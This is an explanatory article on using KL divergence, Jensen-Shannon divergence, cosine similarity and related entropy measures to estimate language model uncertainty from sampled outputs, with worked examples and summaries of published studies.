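# KL divergence and cosine similarity between sampled outputs as measures of language model uncertainty

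## What are uncertainty, KL divergence and cosine similarity?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Each prediction usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers. To estimate roughly how far to trust a model, researchers ask it a question several times and measure how much the answers vary. They assume that a model that answers "1912" ten times out of ten is less likely to be wrong than one that answers "1912", "1908" and "1921".

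KL divergence and cosine similarity are two of the tools for measuring this spread, and both are much older than language models. KL divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951, comes from statistics and compares two probability distributions. Cosine similarity comes from geometry and compares two vectors, so a second program must first turn each answer into a vector. Both formulas are simple, and most of the difficulty is in choosing their inputs, which depends on what a language model outputs.

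### From a prompt to a distribution over texts

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the model computes one number (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to 1. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, describe the loop that follows: the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until an end marker comes up or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $N$ tokens, given the prompt $x$, is therefore a product:

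$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each make an answer with a probability of about 0.35. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that the negative logarithm of this product grows in proportion to length, so a long answer can look uncertain just because it is long.

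The software can pick tokens in more than one way. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token, which gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random, so that a token with probability 0.2 comes up in a fifth of the draws. A *sampled output* is one answer drawn like this from start to finish. The *temperature* $T$ controls how random the draws are, by dividing every logit $z_i$ before the softmax:

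$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and at temperature 2 about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. NYU's *Effect of Temperature*, a guide for university users, gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The sun is shining and the sky is". At temperature 0.1 the ending is almost certainly "blue", while at 2.0 it might be "listening to old radio static". Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. The spread of sampled outputs therefore depends on the settings as well as the model.

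Developers cannot freely use these settings with some of the strongest recent models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities unless reasoning effort is set to "none", an option GPT-6 Astra does not offer. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the documentation for an Anthropic model released in June 2026, the model accepts only a temperature of 1.0. Anyone measuring GPT-6 Astra's uncertainty from outside can therefore use only its answers. This is one reason so much of the research uses open models, where researchers can read every probability.

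Whatever the settings, the model assigns a prompt a distribution over texts, and any one answer is a single draw from it. Nobody can write out the whole distribution, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ texts of just ten tokens. Researchers either estimate the distribution from a few samples or use only a part that they can list in full, such as the probabilities of the next token, or of the letters A to D in a multiple-choice question.

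### Uncertainty, confidence and correctness

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 159 papers in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* and noted that researchers often use "uncertainty" and "confidence" interchangeably. The two are worth distinguishing from each other and from correctness.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia 100 times and answers "Sydney" 60 times and "Canberra" 40 times. *Uncertainty* is the spread of the model's predictions, so it describes the whole 60–40 split. *Confidence* is the model's degree of belief that a particular answer is right. A common estimate is the answer's share of the samples, here 0.6 for "Sydney" and 0.4 for "Canberra". *Correctness* is agreement with a reference answer, so only "Canberra" is correct. Whether an answer agrees with the reference can depend on the matching rule. If the reference is "10 cents", a rule that compares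 meanings would accept "0.10 dollars", but one that compares letters would not.

Uncertainty is harder to check than KL divergence or cosine similarity because there is no ground truth for how uncertain a model should have been. Researchers therefore validate an uncertainty score indirectly, by testing whether it predicts something that does have a ground truth. In 146 of the 159 papers, that is correctness. But a score can show no uncertainty when the model is wrong. If the model above had answered "Sydney" 100 times, its answers would have had zero spread and still been wrong. This is called a *confident error*. Liang and colleagues give an example from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small open model whose sampled answers to a math question agreed on a wrong result. No method of comparing the answers can detect such an error, because there is no difference between them to measure.

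Uncertainty is also divided by its source, a distinction older than language models. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the task, and *epistemic* uncertainty from a lack of knowledge. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives a fair coin as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, since no amount of training data would let a model improve on a 50% probability of heads. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data. According to Xia and colleagues, aleatoric uncertainty in language models arises from vague prompts and questions with several valid answers, and epistemic uncertainty from concepts that were rare in the training data.

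Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric (irreducible) or epistemic (due to a lack of knowledge) depends on how the problem is set up. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of two classes of objects that overlap when only one feature of each object is known. Within the overlap, the class looks random, and more examples of the same sort will not help. Adding a second feature may separate the classes perfectly. The uncertainty is then about where the line between the classes runs, which can be learned, though this takes more data than before because the problem has an extra dimension. Prompts are similar. "When did the war end?" has many valid answers until the prompt says which war, and any spread that remains after that is more plausibly due to a lack of knowledge.

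Some recent papers on language models question the distinction. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls it "too crude" for these systems, though perhaps useful as a conceptual foundation. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) drops it, arguing that researchers who do draw it compute the underlying probabilities and entropies in the same way for both kinds. In practice, ten different answers from one model don't show whether the question was vague or the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

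### Entropy, KL divergence and Jensen-Shannon divergence

For a distribution $P$ over a list of outcomes, the standard measure of spread is *entropy*:

$$H(P) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The *surprise* of an outcome $i$ with probability $p_i$ is $-\ln p_i$, which is zero for a certain outcome and large for a rare one. Entropy is the average surprise, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If a model gives three possible answers the probabilities $P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, the entropy is about 0.80 nats. The flatter distribution $Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ has an entropy of about 1.03 nats, close to the maximum for three outcomes, $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

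Entropy describes one distribution. KL divergence takes two:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is the average extra surprise from using $Q$ to predict outcomes that in fact follow $P$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. For the $P$ and $Q$ above:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = 0.7 \ln \tfrac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln \tfrac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.236 - 0.081 - 0.069 \approx 0.085$$

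In the other direction, the sum is $-0.168 + 0.122 + 0.139$, or about 0.092. The two results differ because the first sum weights each log-ratio by $P$ and the second by $Q$. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense, and a value means little without knowing which distribution came first.

The gap between 0.085 and 0.092 is small, but the asymmetry can be extreme. If we replace $Q$ with $R = (0.8, 0.2, 0)$, which gives the third answer zero probability, the sum for $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, R)$ contains the term $0.1 \ln (0.1/0)$, which is infinite. This is because $P$ produces the third answer a tenth of the time, and that answer is infinitely surprising to anyone who predicts with $R$. The reverse, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(R \,\|\, P)$, is only 0.107, because an outcome that never happens under $R$ contributes nothing to the average.

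A softmax with finite logits gives every token some probability, however small, so the KL divergence between two full next-token distributions is finite. Top-p sampling sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to exactly zero, which can make the divergence infinite. Estimating a distribution by counting samples can also produce zeros. For example, an answer with a true probability of 0.1 has about a 35% chance of not appearing in ten samples, in which case its estimated probability is zero.

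*Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

$M$ is zero only where both distributions are zero, so the result is always finite. Swapping the two distributions doesn't change it, and it cannot exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. It is about 0.022 for $P$ and $Q$, and about 0.036 for $P$ and $R$, for which KL divergence gave infinity.

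All this measures how far two distributions differ, which is not yet the uncertainty of anything. The link to uncertainty runs through the two kinds described earlier. Suppose $P$ and $Q$ are the predictions of two models, both of them plausible given the training data. Their average $M = (0.6, 0.25, 0.15)$ has an entropy of 0.938 nats, and the average of their separate entropies is 0.916. The difference is 0.022, exactly the Jensen-Shannon divergence. On the standard Bayesian reading, which Liang and colleagues set out, the first figure is the total uncertainty, the second its aleatoric part (the spread that remains inside each model) and the difference its epistemic part (the disagreement between models):

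$$\text{total entropy} = \text{average entropy within models} + \text{disagreement between models}$$

In this example, nearly all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one model had given all its probability to the first answer and the other had given all of its probability to the second, neither model would have been uncertain on its own, and the whole 0.693 nats would have come from their disagreement. With more than two models, one can average the KL divergence over all pairs. Liang and colleagues stress that the formula needs a distribution over model parameters, which is seldom practical to approximate for language models because they have so many parameters, often inaccessible ones. Sampling repeatedly from one fixed model does not provide this distribution.

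### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Cosine similarity starts from the answers themselves. An encoder model, normally much smaller than the language model and separate from it, assigns each text an *embedding*: a vector, typically with hundreds of coordinates, placed so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Xia and colleagues give Sentence-BERT as the usual example of such an encoder. The cosine similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

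$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For example, $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (4, 3)$ both have length 5, and the numerator is $12 + 12 = 24$, so their similarity is $24/25 = 0.96$, an angle of about 16 degrees. The similarity between $u$ and $(-4, 3)$ is 0 because they are at right angles. The similarity between $u$ and $(6, 8)$ is 1 because only direction matters and they point the same way. The lowest possible value is −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions.

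To measure uncertainty with cosine similarity, we sample several answers, compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair, and treat a low average as high uncertainty. Depending on the encoder, answers with similar embeddings may still disagree on the facts.

KL divergence compares distributions, while cosine similarity compares individual answers. If one model always answers "Paris" and another always answers "It's Paris", and each string counts as a separate outcome, the KL divergence between the models is infinite and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum, because neither formula accounts for how similar two outcomes are. A reasonable encoder would place the two strings close together, with a cosine near 1. But the cosine between "Paris" and "Rome" is the same whether the model says "Rome" half the time or once in a thousand samples. Probability affects a cosine-based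 score only through how often each answer appears in the sample. KL divergence therefore requires deciding beforehand which texts count as the same outcome, and cosine similarity requires enough samples to represent the distribution. Cosine similarity can also be computed from text alone, which is often reason enough to choose it for a model like GPT-6 Astra.

### Entailment models and semantic entropy

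The main alternative to both handles the "Paris" problem by grouping answers that share a meaning and computing an ordinary entropy over the groups. The motivation, given in the July 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, is that token probabilities mix variation in wording with uncertainty about meaning.

An *entailment model* does the sorting. This is a classifier that takes two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or is neutral to it, a task called natural language inference (NLI). Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. They attach the question to each answer first, because "Paris." entails "The capital of France is Paris" only when it is read as a reply to that question. Sameness of meaning is transitive, so a new answer needs to be compared with only one member of each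 existing group, which saves a lot of computation. They used a DeBERTa-large model and checked it against hand labels for 300 generated answers. It correctly classified whether answers meant the same thing in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, where the questions are about a given passage.

*Semantic entropy* is the entropy of the distribution over these groups. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The ordinary entropy is 0.94 nats, and the semantic entropy is the same because the three answers differ in meaning. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the ordinary entropy is still 0.94, but the semantic entropy falls to 0.33 because the two Paris answers form one group with probability 0.9.

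Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) brought the method to a wide audience with *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. They aimed to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which excludes errors that a model repeats every time. They also introduced a version that counts the samples in each group instead of using token probabilities. Nine samples in one group and one in another give the same entropy of 0.33.

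Some methods also use the probability that an entailment model assigns to "entailment" as the similarity of two answers. Researchers can therefore use either an entailment model or an encoder with cosine similarity in the same method, and compare the results.

### How to tell whether an uncertainty score is any good

Researchers in this area repeatedly use two measures to evaluate uncertainty scores. The first, *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well the scores rank wrong answers above right ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. If three right answers have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.4 and 0.9, there are six pairs of a wrong answer and a right one. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of them (the exception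 is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The second concerns *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of correct answers. *Expected calibration error* sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bins:

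$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n} \, \bigl| \mathrm{accuracy}_m - \mathrm{confidence}_m \bigr|$$

For example, a model might give ten answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which seven are right, and another ten with a confidence of 0.6, of which six are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the error, which is the average gap, is 0.10.

If all 20 answers instead get the same confidence of 0.65, which is the overall accuracy, the calibration error drops to zero, but the score can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Liang and colleagues warn of this case. The reverse can also happen, since halving every uncertainty score can ruin the calibration without changing the ranking or the AUROC. Of the 146 papers in their survey that test against correctness, 81 report only ranking measures. A good AUROC for a cosine-based score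 means that wrong answers tend to come with more spread than right ones, but it doesn't justify reading an average dissimilarity of 0.3 as a 30% chance of error.

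## How can KL divergence be computed from sampled outputs?

KL divergence compares two distributions, but repeated sampling from one model with one prompt gives draws from only one. The true KL divergence between the distributions that produced any two answers is therefore exactly zero, however different the answers look. This holds even when the model is very uncertain, as when it answers "1912" half the time and "1921" the other half.

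Counts obscure this because they almost never give exactly zero. Suppose someone asks a yes-or-no question ten times and gets eight "yes" and two "no", then asks the same model ten more times and gets six and four. With the shares as probabilities, the divergence is

$$0.8 \ln \tfrac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.2 \ln \tfrac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.230 - 0.139 \approx 0.09 \text{ nats}$$

All of this is sampling noise. If the model's true probability of "yes" is 0.7, the number of "yes" answers in two batches of ten will differ by two or more about 46% of the time. As a rule of thumb, if there are $K$ possible answers, all fairly common, the expected KL divergence between two batches of $n$ answers from the same source is about $(K-1)/n$. With two possible answers, that is 0.1 nats for ten samples and 0.01 nats for a hundred. A divergence computed from counts therefore needs to be compared with a baseline,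 most simply the divergence between two batches from the same prompt.

### What can vary

KL divergence measures only noise unless the second distribution comes from a change in the wording of the question, the context, the model's parameters or the choice of model. The formulas are the same in all four cases, but the results mean different things.

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) rewords each question several times and samples answers to every version. It treats the spread between versions as epistemic uncertainty, because that spread comes from the model's sensitivity to phrasing. The average spread within a version is treated as aleatoric uncertainty. The paper's score uses the variance of embeddings, but the same split works with entropies and KL divergences.

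*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that varies the context by adding different clarifications to an ambiguous question. This reverses the labels, so disagreement between clarifications counts as aleatoric, because it comes from the question's ambiguity, and the spread that remains within a clarification counts as epistemic. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) describes a version for sampled answers, which sorts the answers to all the clarifications into one shared set of meaning groups and compares the entropy of the pooled counts with the entropy within each clarification, averaged across clarifications.

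Suppose the question "When did the war end?" has two clarifications, one for each world war. If all five answers to the first are "1918" and all five answers to the second are "1945", the pooled entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats and the entropy within each clarification is zero. The method therefore attributes all the uncertainty to the question. If two paraphrases had produced the same ten answers, perhaps because each wording suggested a different war, the paraphrase method would attribute the same 0.693 nats to the model's lack of knowledge, so the value alone is not enough to identify the source of the uncertainty.

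Varying the parameters is closest to the Bayesian theory, but according to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), the resulting measure, mutual information, can't be tractably estimated for models as large as language models. Researchers can approximate it with a few separately trained models (an ensemble), which multiplies the compute needed for training. Some ensembles use less compute by branching off from one partly trained model or adding small trainable parts to a finished one. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that the later the members branch, the less they disagree, so a low divergence within one of these ensembles may only reflect the training its members share.

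The last option is to compare different existing models, which requires no training. But such models also differ in their training data and general ability, so a weak model may disagree with a strong one even when the strong one reliably gives the correct answer.

### Which distributions can be compared

The most direct choice is to compare the two models' *next-token distributions* on the same prompt, before either has generated any text. The KL divergence is then an exact sum over the vocabulary and needs no sampling. For a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer, this is the only comparison needed.

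Longer answers cause trouble as soon as they part. Suppose one begins "It ended in" and the other "The treaty was". The fourth token of the first is probably a year, and the fourth token of the second is probably "signed". The KL divergence at that position is large even if both answers go on to give 1918. The remedy is to fix one answer and have both models predict each of its tokens in turn. If the fixed answers are samples from $P$, the average of the summed token divergences is exactly the KL divergence between the distributions over whole answers:

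$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P} \sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\bigr)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. This requires every next-token probability from both models, and the two must share a vocabulary.

When two models have different vocabularies, their distributions can be compared over a fixed list of answers instead. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024), a test of factual knowledge, turns each possible answer into a full sentence and uses the model to compute the sentence's log-likelihood. In the paper's example, "The capital of Uganda is" gets −6.2 when completed with Kampala, −7.1 with Bandar Seri Begawan, −8.4 with Thimphu and −9.8 with Buenos Aires. *BEAR* uses these scores only to rank the options, but a softmax turns them into a distribution of about 0.65, 0.26, 0.07 and 0.02, which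 can be compared with another model's distribution over the same four sentences. The comparison doesn't cover answers that are not on the list.

*Whole-answer probabilities* need less access. It is enough to sample from one model and obtain the probability of each sampled text under both. The average log-ratio is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one that replaces a sum over all possible answers with an average over random draws:

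$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \ln \frac{P(y^{(s)})}{Q(y^{(s)})}, \qquad y^{(s)} \sim P$$

The estimate is very noisy with few samples. For $P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, the true divergence is 0.085. If five draws produce the first answer three times and each of the others once, the estimate is −0.018, although a KL divergence can never be negative. The samples must also come from the distribution that supplies the probabilities. Drawing answers at temperature 0.5 and scoring them at temperature 1 does not correctly estimate the divergence at either temperature. Each string is a separate outcome, so differences in wording count as much as differences in meaning.

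Estimating probabilities from *counts* requires only text, so it also works for models like GPT-6 Astra that return no probabilities. The researcher samples answers under each condition, groups them by final answer or by meaning, and uses each group's share of that condition's samples as its probability. The answers from all conditions have to be grouped together. Lin and Sie (2026), in *Quantifying the Reproducibility of Astrophysical Methods with Large Language Models*, asked models to reconstruct a data-analysis method from a paper's title, then from the title and abstract, and then with the methods section added. They clustered the reconstructions from all three stages at once because categories from separate clusterings would not have been comparable.

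Zero counts remain a problem. If one prompt gives ten "yes" and another gives seven "yes" and three "no", the KL divergence of the second from the first is infinite. Smoothing avoids this by adding a small constant to every count, but the result depends heavily on the constant. In this example, it is about 0.25 nats with a constant of 1, 0.39 with 0.5 and 0.80 with 0.1. Jensen-Shannon divergence gives 0.117 nats and needs no constant, which is why Lin and Sie use it. Sampling noise still affects it, so the 8/2 and 6/4 splits from the beginning of this section have a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.024 nats even though the true value is zero.

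### What to compare each distribution with

Suppose there are now $M$ distributions $q_1, \dots, q_M$ over the same outcomes, one for each model or paraphrase, with the average $\bar q$. They could be compared with a fixed reference, with their average or with each other. One identity connects all of these choices. For any reference distribution $r$,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_m \,\|\, r) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_m \,\|\, \bar q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q \,\|\, r)$$

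To see why, write $\ln (q_m/r)$ as $\ln (q_m/\bar q) + \ln (\bar q/r)$. The second logarithm does not depend on $m$, so averaging over $m$ replaces its weights $q_m$ with $\bar q$.

The simplest reference is the *uniform* distribution $U$, which gives each of $K$ outcomes the probability $1/K$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, U) = \sum_i p_i \ln (K p_i) = \ln K - H(P)$$

The KL divergence to uniform needs only one distribution, so it is the only KL divergence that makes sense for repeated samples from one model with one prompt. High values mean confidence, and as long as $K$ stays the same, the measure ranks questions in exactly the reverse order of entropy. In the Uganda example, the entropy is 0.89 nats and the KL divergence to uniform is $1.39 - 0.89 \approx 0.49$ nats.

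The opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, P)$, weights all outcomes equally, so it depends heavily on how improbable the unlikely ones are. A score called self-certainty averages it over the tokens of an answer. Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems*, used self-certainty to break ties between three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that debated grade-school math problems. Accuracy was 84.9% with self-certainty, close to the 84.3% with entropy, and about 81% with random tie-breaking.

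With the *average* $\bar q$ as the reference, the last term of the identity disappears. What remains is *mutual information*:

$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_m \,\|\, \bar q) = H(\bar q) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(q_m)$$

This is the "disagreement between models" from the Bayesian decomposition, and for two distributions it is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is called mutual information because it measures how much learning which model produced an answer reveals about the answer. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) also interprets it as the smallest possible average KL divergence from the models' distributions to a single distribution that represents them all. That minimum is reached at $\bar q$. Like any KL divergence, mutual information does not account for how similar the outcomes are.

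The reference could also be the *truth*, $p$. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, start from the average surprise that the models' own predictions would cause someone who knew the true distribution. They show that it splits into three parts:

$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_i q_m(i) \ln p(i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q \,\|\, p) + I + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(q_m)$$

The last two parts are the usual epistemic and aleatoric terms, which we can compute from the predictions alone. The first part is the gap between the average prediction and reality, and computing it requires knowing the answer. If every model makes the same mistake, the mutual information is zero and the whole mistake is in the first part.

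Finally, the distributions can be compared with *each other*. If each $q_j$ takes a turn as the reference $r$, averaging the identity over $j$ gives

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m}\sum_{j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_m \,\|\, q_j)}_{\text{expected pairwise KL}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_m \,\|\, \bar q)}_{\text{mutual information}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q \,\|\, q_j)}_{\text{reverse mutual information}}$$

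*Reverse mutual information* is therefore the difference between the other two. It measures how unlikely outcomes drawn from the models' average distribution are under the individual models, on average.

Suppose one model assigns "yes" and "no" probabilities of (0.9, 0.1), and another assigns (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each model alone has an entropy of 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.368. The KL divergence from either model to the other is $0.9 \ln 9 - 0.1 \ln 9 \approx 1.758$. Two of the four ordered pairs match a model with itself and contribute zero, so the expected pairwise KL divergence is half of 1.758, or 0.879. The reverse mutual information is $0.5 \ln \tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln \tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.511$, and adding it to the mutual information of 0.368 also gives 0.879. The KL divergence from each model to the uniform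 distribution is also 0.368, but only because the models' average is uniform.

Published formulas differ on whether to count the self-pairs. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* counts them and divides by $M^2$, while *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) leaves them out and divides by $M(M-1)$, which would make the result in the example 1.758. With ten models, the second formula's result is only 11% larger. Counting the self-pairs keeps the identity exact, but leaving them out makes sense when the models stand for a much larger population, in which two random draws would almost never be the same model. Either formula is fine, but their values are not comparable when the ensemble is small.

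### Estimating disagreement over whole sentences

These formulas are easy to apply to a short list of outcomes. For translations or long answers, the sums run over every possible text, so they must be estimated by Monte Carlo sampling. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) worked out this approach for translation and speech recognition and introduced reverse mutual information, mostly for practical reasons.

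To estimate mutual information correctly, one has to pick a model at random, sample a text from that model alone, and record the logarithm of its probability under the model divided by its probability under the ensemble average. But an ensemble in normal use averages its members' predictions and produces its output from the average, so this takes a separate run of every model. Reverse mutual information needs samples from the average $\bar P$, which normal use already provides:

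$$\text{reverse mutual information} \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{1}{L_s} \ln \frac{\bar P(y^{(s)} \mid x)}{P_m(y^{(s)} \mid x)}, \qquad y^{(s)} \sim \bar P$$

Dividing by $L_s$, the number of tokens, corrects for length. A token-level shortcut computes the disagreement over the next token at every position of a sampled text and averages the results. This takes little compute for all three measures, but for mutual information and expected pairwise KL divergence it does not converge to the right value even with unlimited samples, because the texts are sampled from the average of the models rather than from the individual models. In their experiments, Malinin and Gales replaced random sampling with beam search, which keeps a few of the most likely partial sentences at each step, and weighted the results by probability.

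They trained ten translation models for each of two language pairs and six speech recognition models. Within each group, the models differed only in their random starting point. They first tested how well each measure identified bad outputs by replacing the most uncertain outputs with reference texts, a few at a time, and measuring how fast the quality rose, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 100 is ideal. Total entropy scored highest, with 45.8 on English–German translation, compared with 28.9 for reverse mutual information, 27.3 for mutual information and 26.3 for expected pairwise KL divergence. On clean recorded speech the gap was smaller, with 65.9 for entropy and 57.2 to 61.0 for the disagreement measures.

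Disagreement did much better on the second test, which was recognizing kinds of input the models had not seen in training. The table gives AUROCs for the English–German models. Here, the AUROC is the probability that an unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a normal one.

| Input | Total entropy | Mutual information | Expected pairwise KL | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
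| Transcribed spoken English | 0.741 | 0.732 | 0.729 | 0.750 |
| English with shuffled words | 0.827 | 0.967 | 0.969 | 0.965 |
| German | 0.349 | 0.761 | 0.799 | 0.892 |
| French | 0.217 | 0.652 | 0.712 | 0.796 |

Given French or German, the models tended to copy the input into the output with high confidence. Total entropy was lower for these sentences than for ordinary English, so it did far worse than chance. The models still differed in their exact probabilities, and the disagreement measures detected this. Reverse mutual information leads partly because the table shows its whole-sentence estimate but uses the token-level shortcut for the two measures to its left. With the shortcut, it scored 0.748 on French, which was still ahead but by less.

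These were specialized translation systems from 2020, and their tendency to copy may not carry over to current language models. But the results illustrate that, in general, total entropy covers the many reasons a single output can be bad, including ambiguity. Disagreement between models is a narrower signal that works best when the problem is unfamiliar input.

### The case for comparing models in pairs

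Malinin and Gales considered mutual information the only one of the three measures that splits cleanly into total and aleatoric uncertainty. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) argue in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* that epistemic uncertainty should instead be measured as the expected loss from using one model's predictions when another model is the true one. Mutual information measures the loss relative to the average of all models, and so treats the average as the truth. But on the Bayesian view, the truth is one of the candidate models, and none of them may predict what the average does.

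In the two-model example, the probability of "yes" is either 0.9 or 0.1. Someone who picks one of the models at random is right half the time, which adds no surprise, and wrong half the time, which adds an average of 1.758 nats. The expected added surprise is 0.879 nats, which is the expected pairwise KL divergence. Total uncertainty also splits into two parts here if it is defined as the average cross-entropy between pairs of models (the average surprise of using one to predict outcomes that follow the other). It is then the entropy of either model plus the expected pairwise KL divergence: $1.204 = 0.325 + 0.879$.

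The argument is convincing for someone who has to commit to a single model. Someone who can use the average will do so, and their expected surprise is then its entropy, 0.693 nats, so mutual information is the natural measure. In experiments by Schweighofer and colleagues, the pairwise measure was better at detecting unusual images in seven of eight comparisons, with AUROC rising from 0.682 to 0.720 in one and from 0.694 to 0.813 in another. In the eighth, AUROC fell from 0.890 to 0.880. The experiments all used image classifiers, so the results are weak evidence about language models.

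Pairwise KL divergence also has no upper limit, a practical weakness that the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* emphasizes. If one model gives an answer a probability of 0.1 and another gives it one in a million, that answer alone adds 1.15 nats to the divergence between them. If the second probability is one in a billion, it adds 1.84 nats, though one in a million and one in a billion are practically the same prediction. Mutual information, by contrast, cannot exceed the smaller of $\ln M$ and $\ln K$. A compromise is to average the Jensen-Shannon divergence over all pairs, which still compares individual models but limits the influence of any one answer. Both pairwise measures require much more computation for large ensembles, because the number of pairs grows with the square of $M$. The survey says that the best choice depends on the ensemble and the data.

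### KL divergence against Jensen-Shannon divergence across paraphrases

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging External and Parametric Knowledge*, compared the two divergences directly on language models. They wanted to know when a model needs to look something up, so their method has the model reword a question and then compares the distributions from both versions at each of the model's layers, the successive stages of processing. In one example, the model correctly answered "Damascus" and "Damascus, Syria" to two versions of a question about where a caliph's father died. When they asked where a Polish film director had studied, it answered "University of Warsaw" to one version and "Poland" to the other, but the right answer was the film school in Łódź.

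Jensen-Shannon divergence rose sharply around layers 15 to 25 when the model got the facts wrong and stayed low when it got them right. KL divergence was high in the middle layers in both cases, so it did not separate them. According to Sui and colleagues, this is because the middle layers respond to sentence structure, which rewording changes, and KL divergence exaggerates the change because it has no upper limit.

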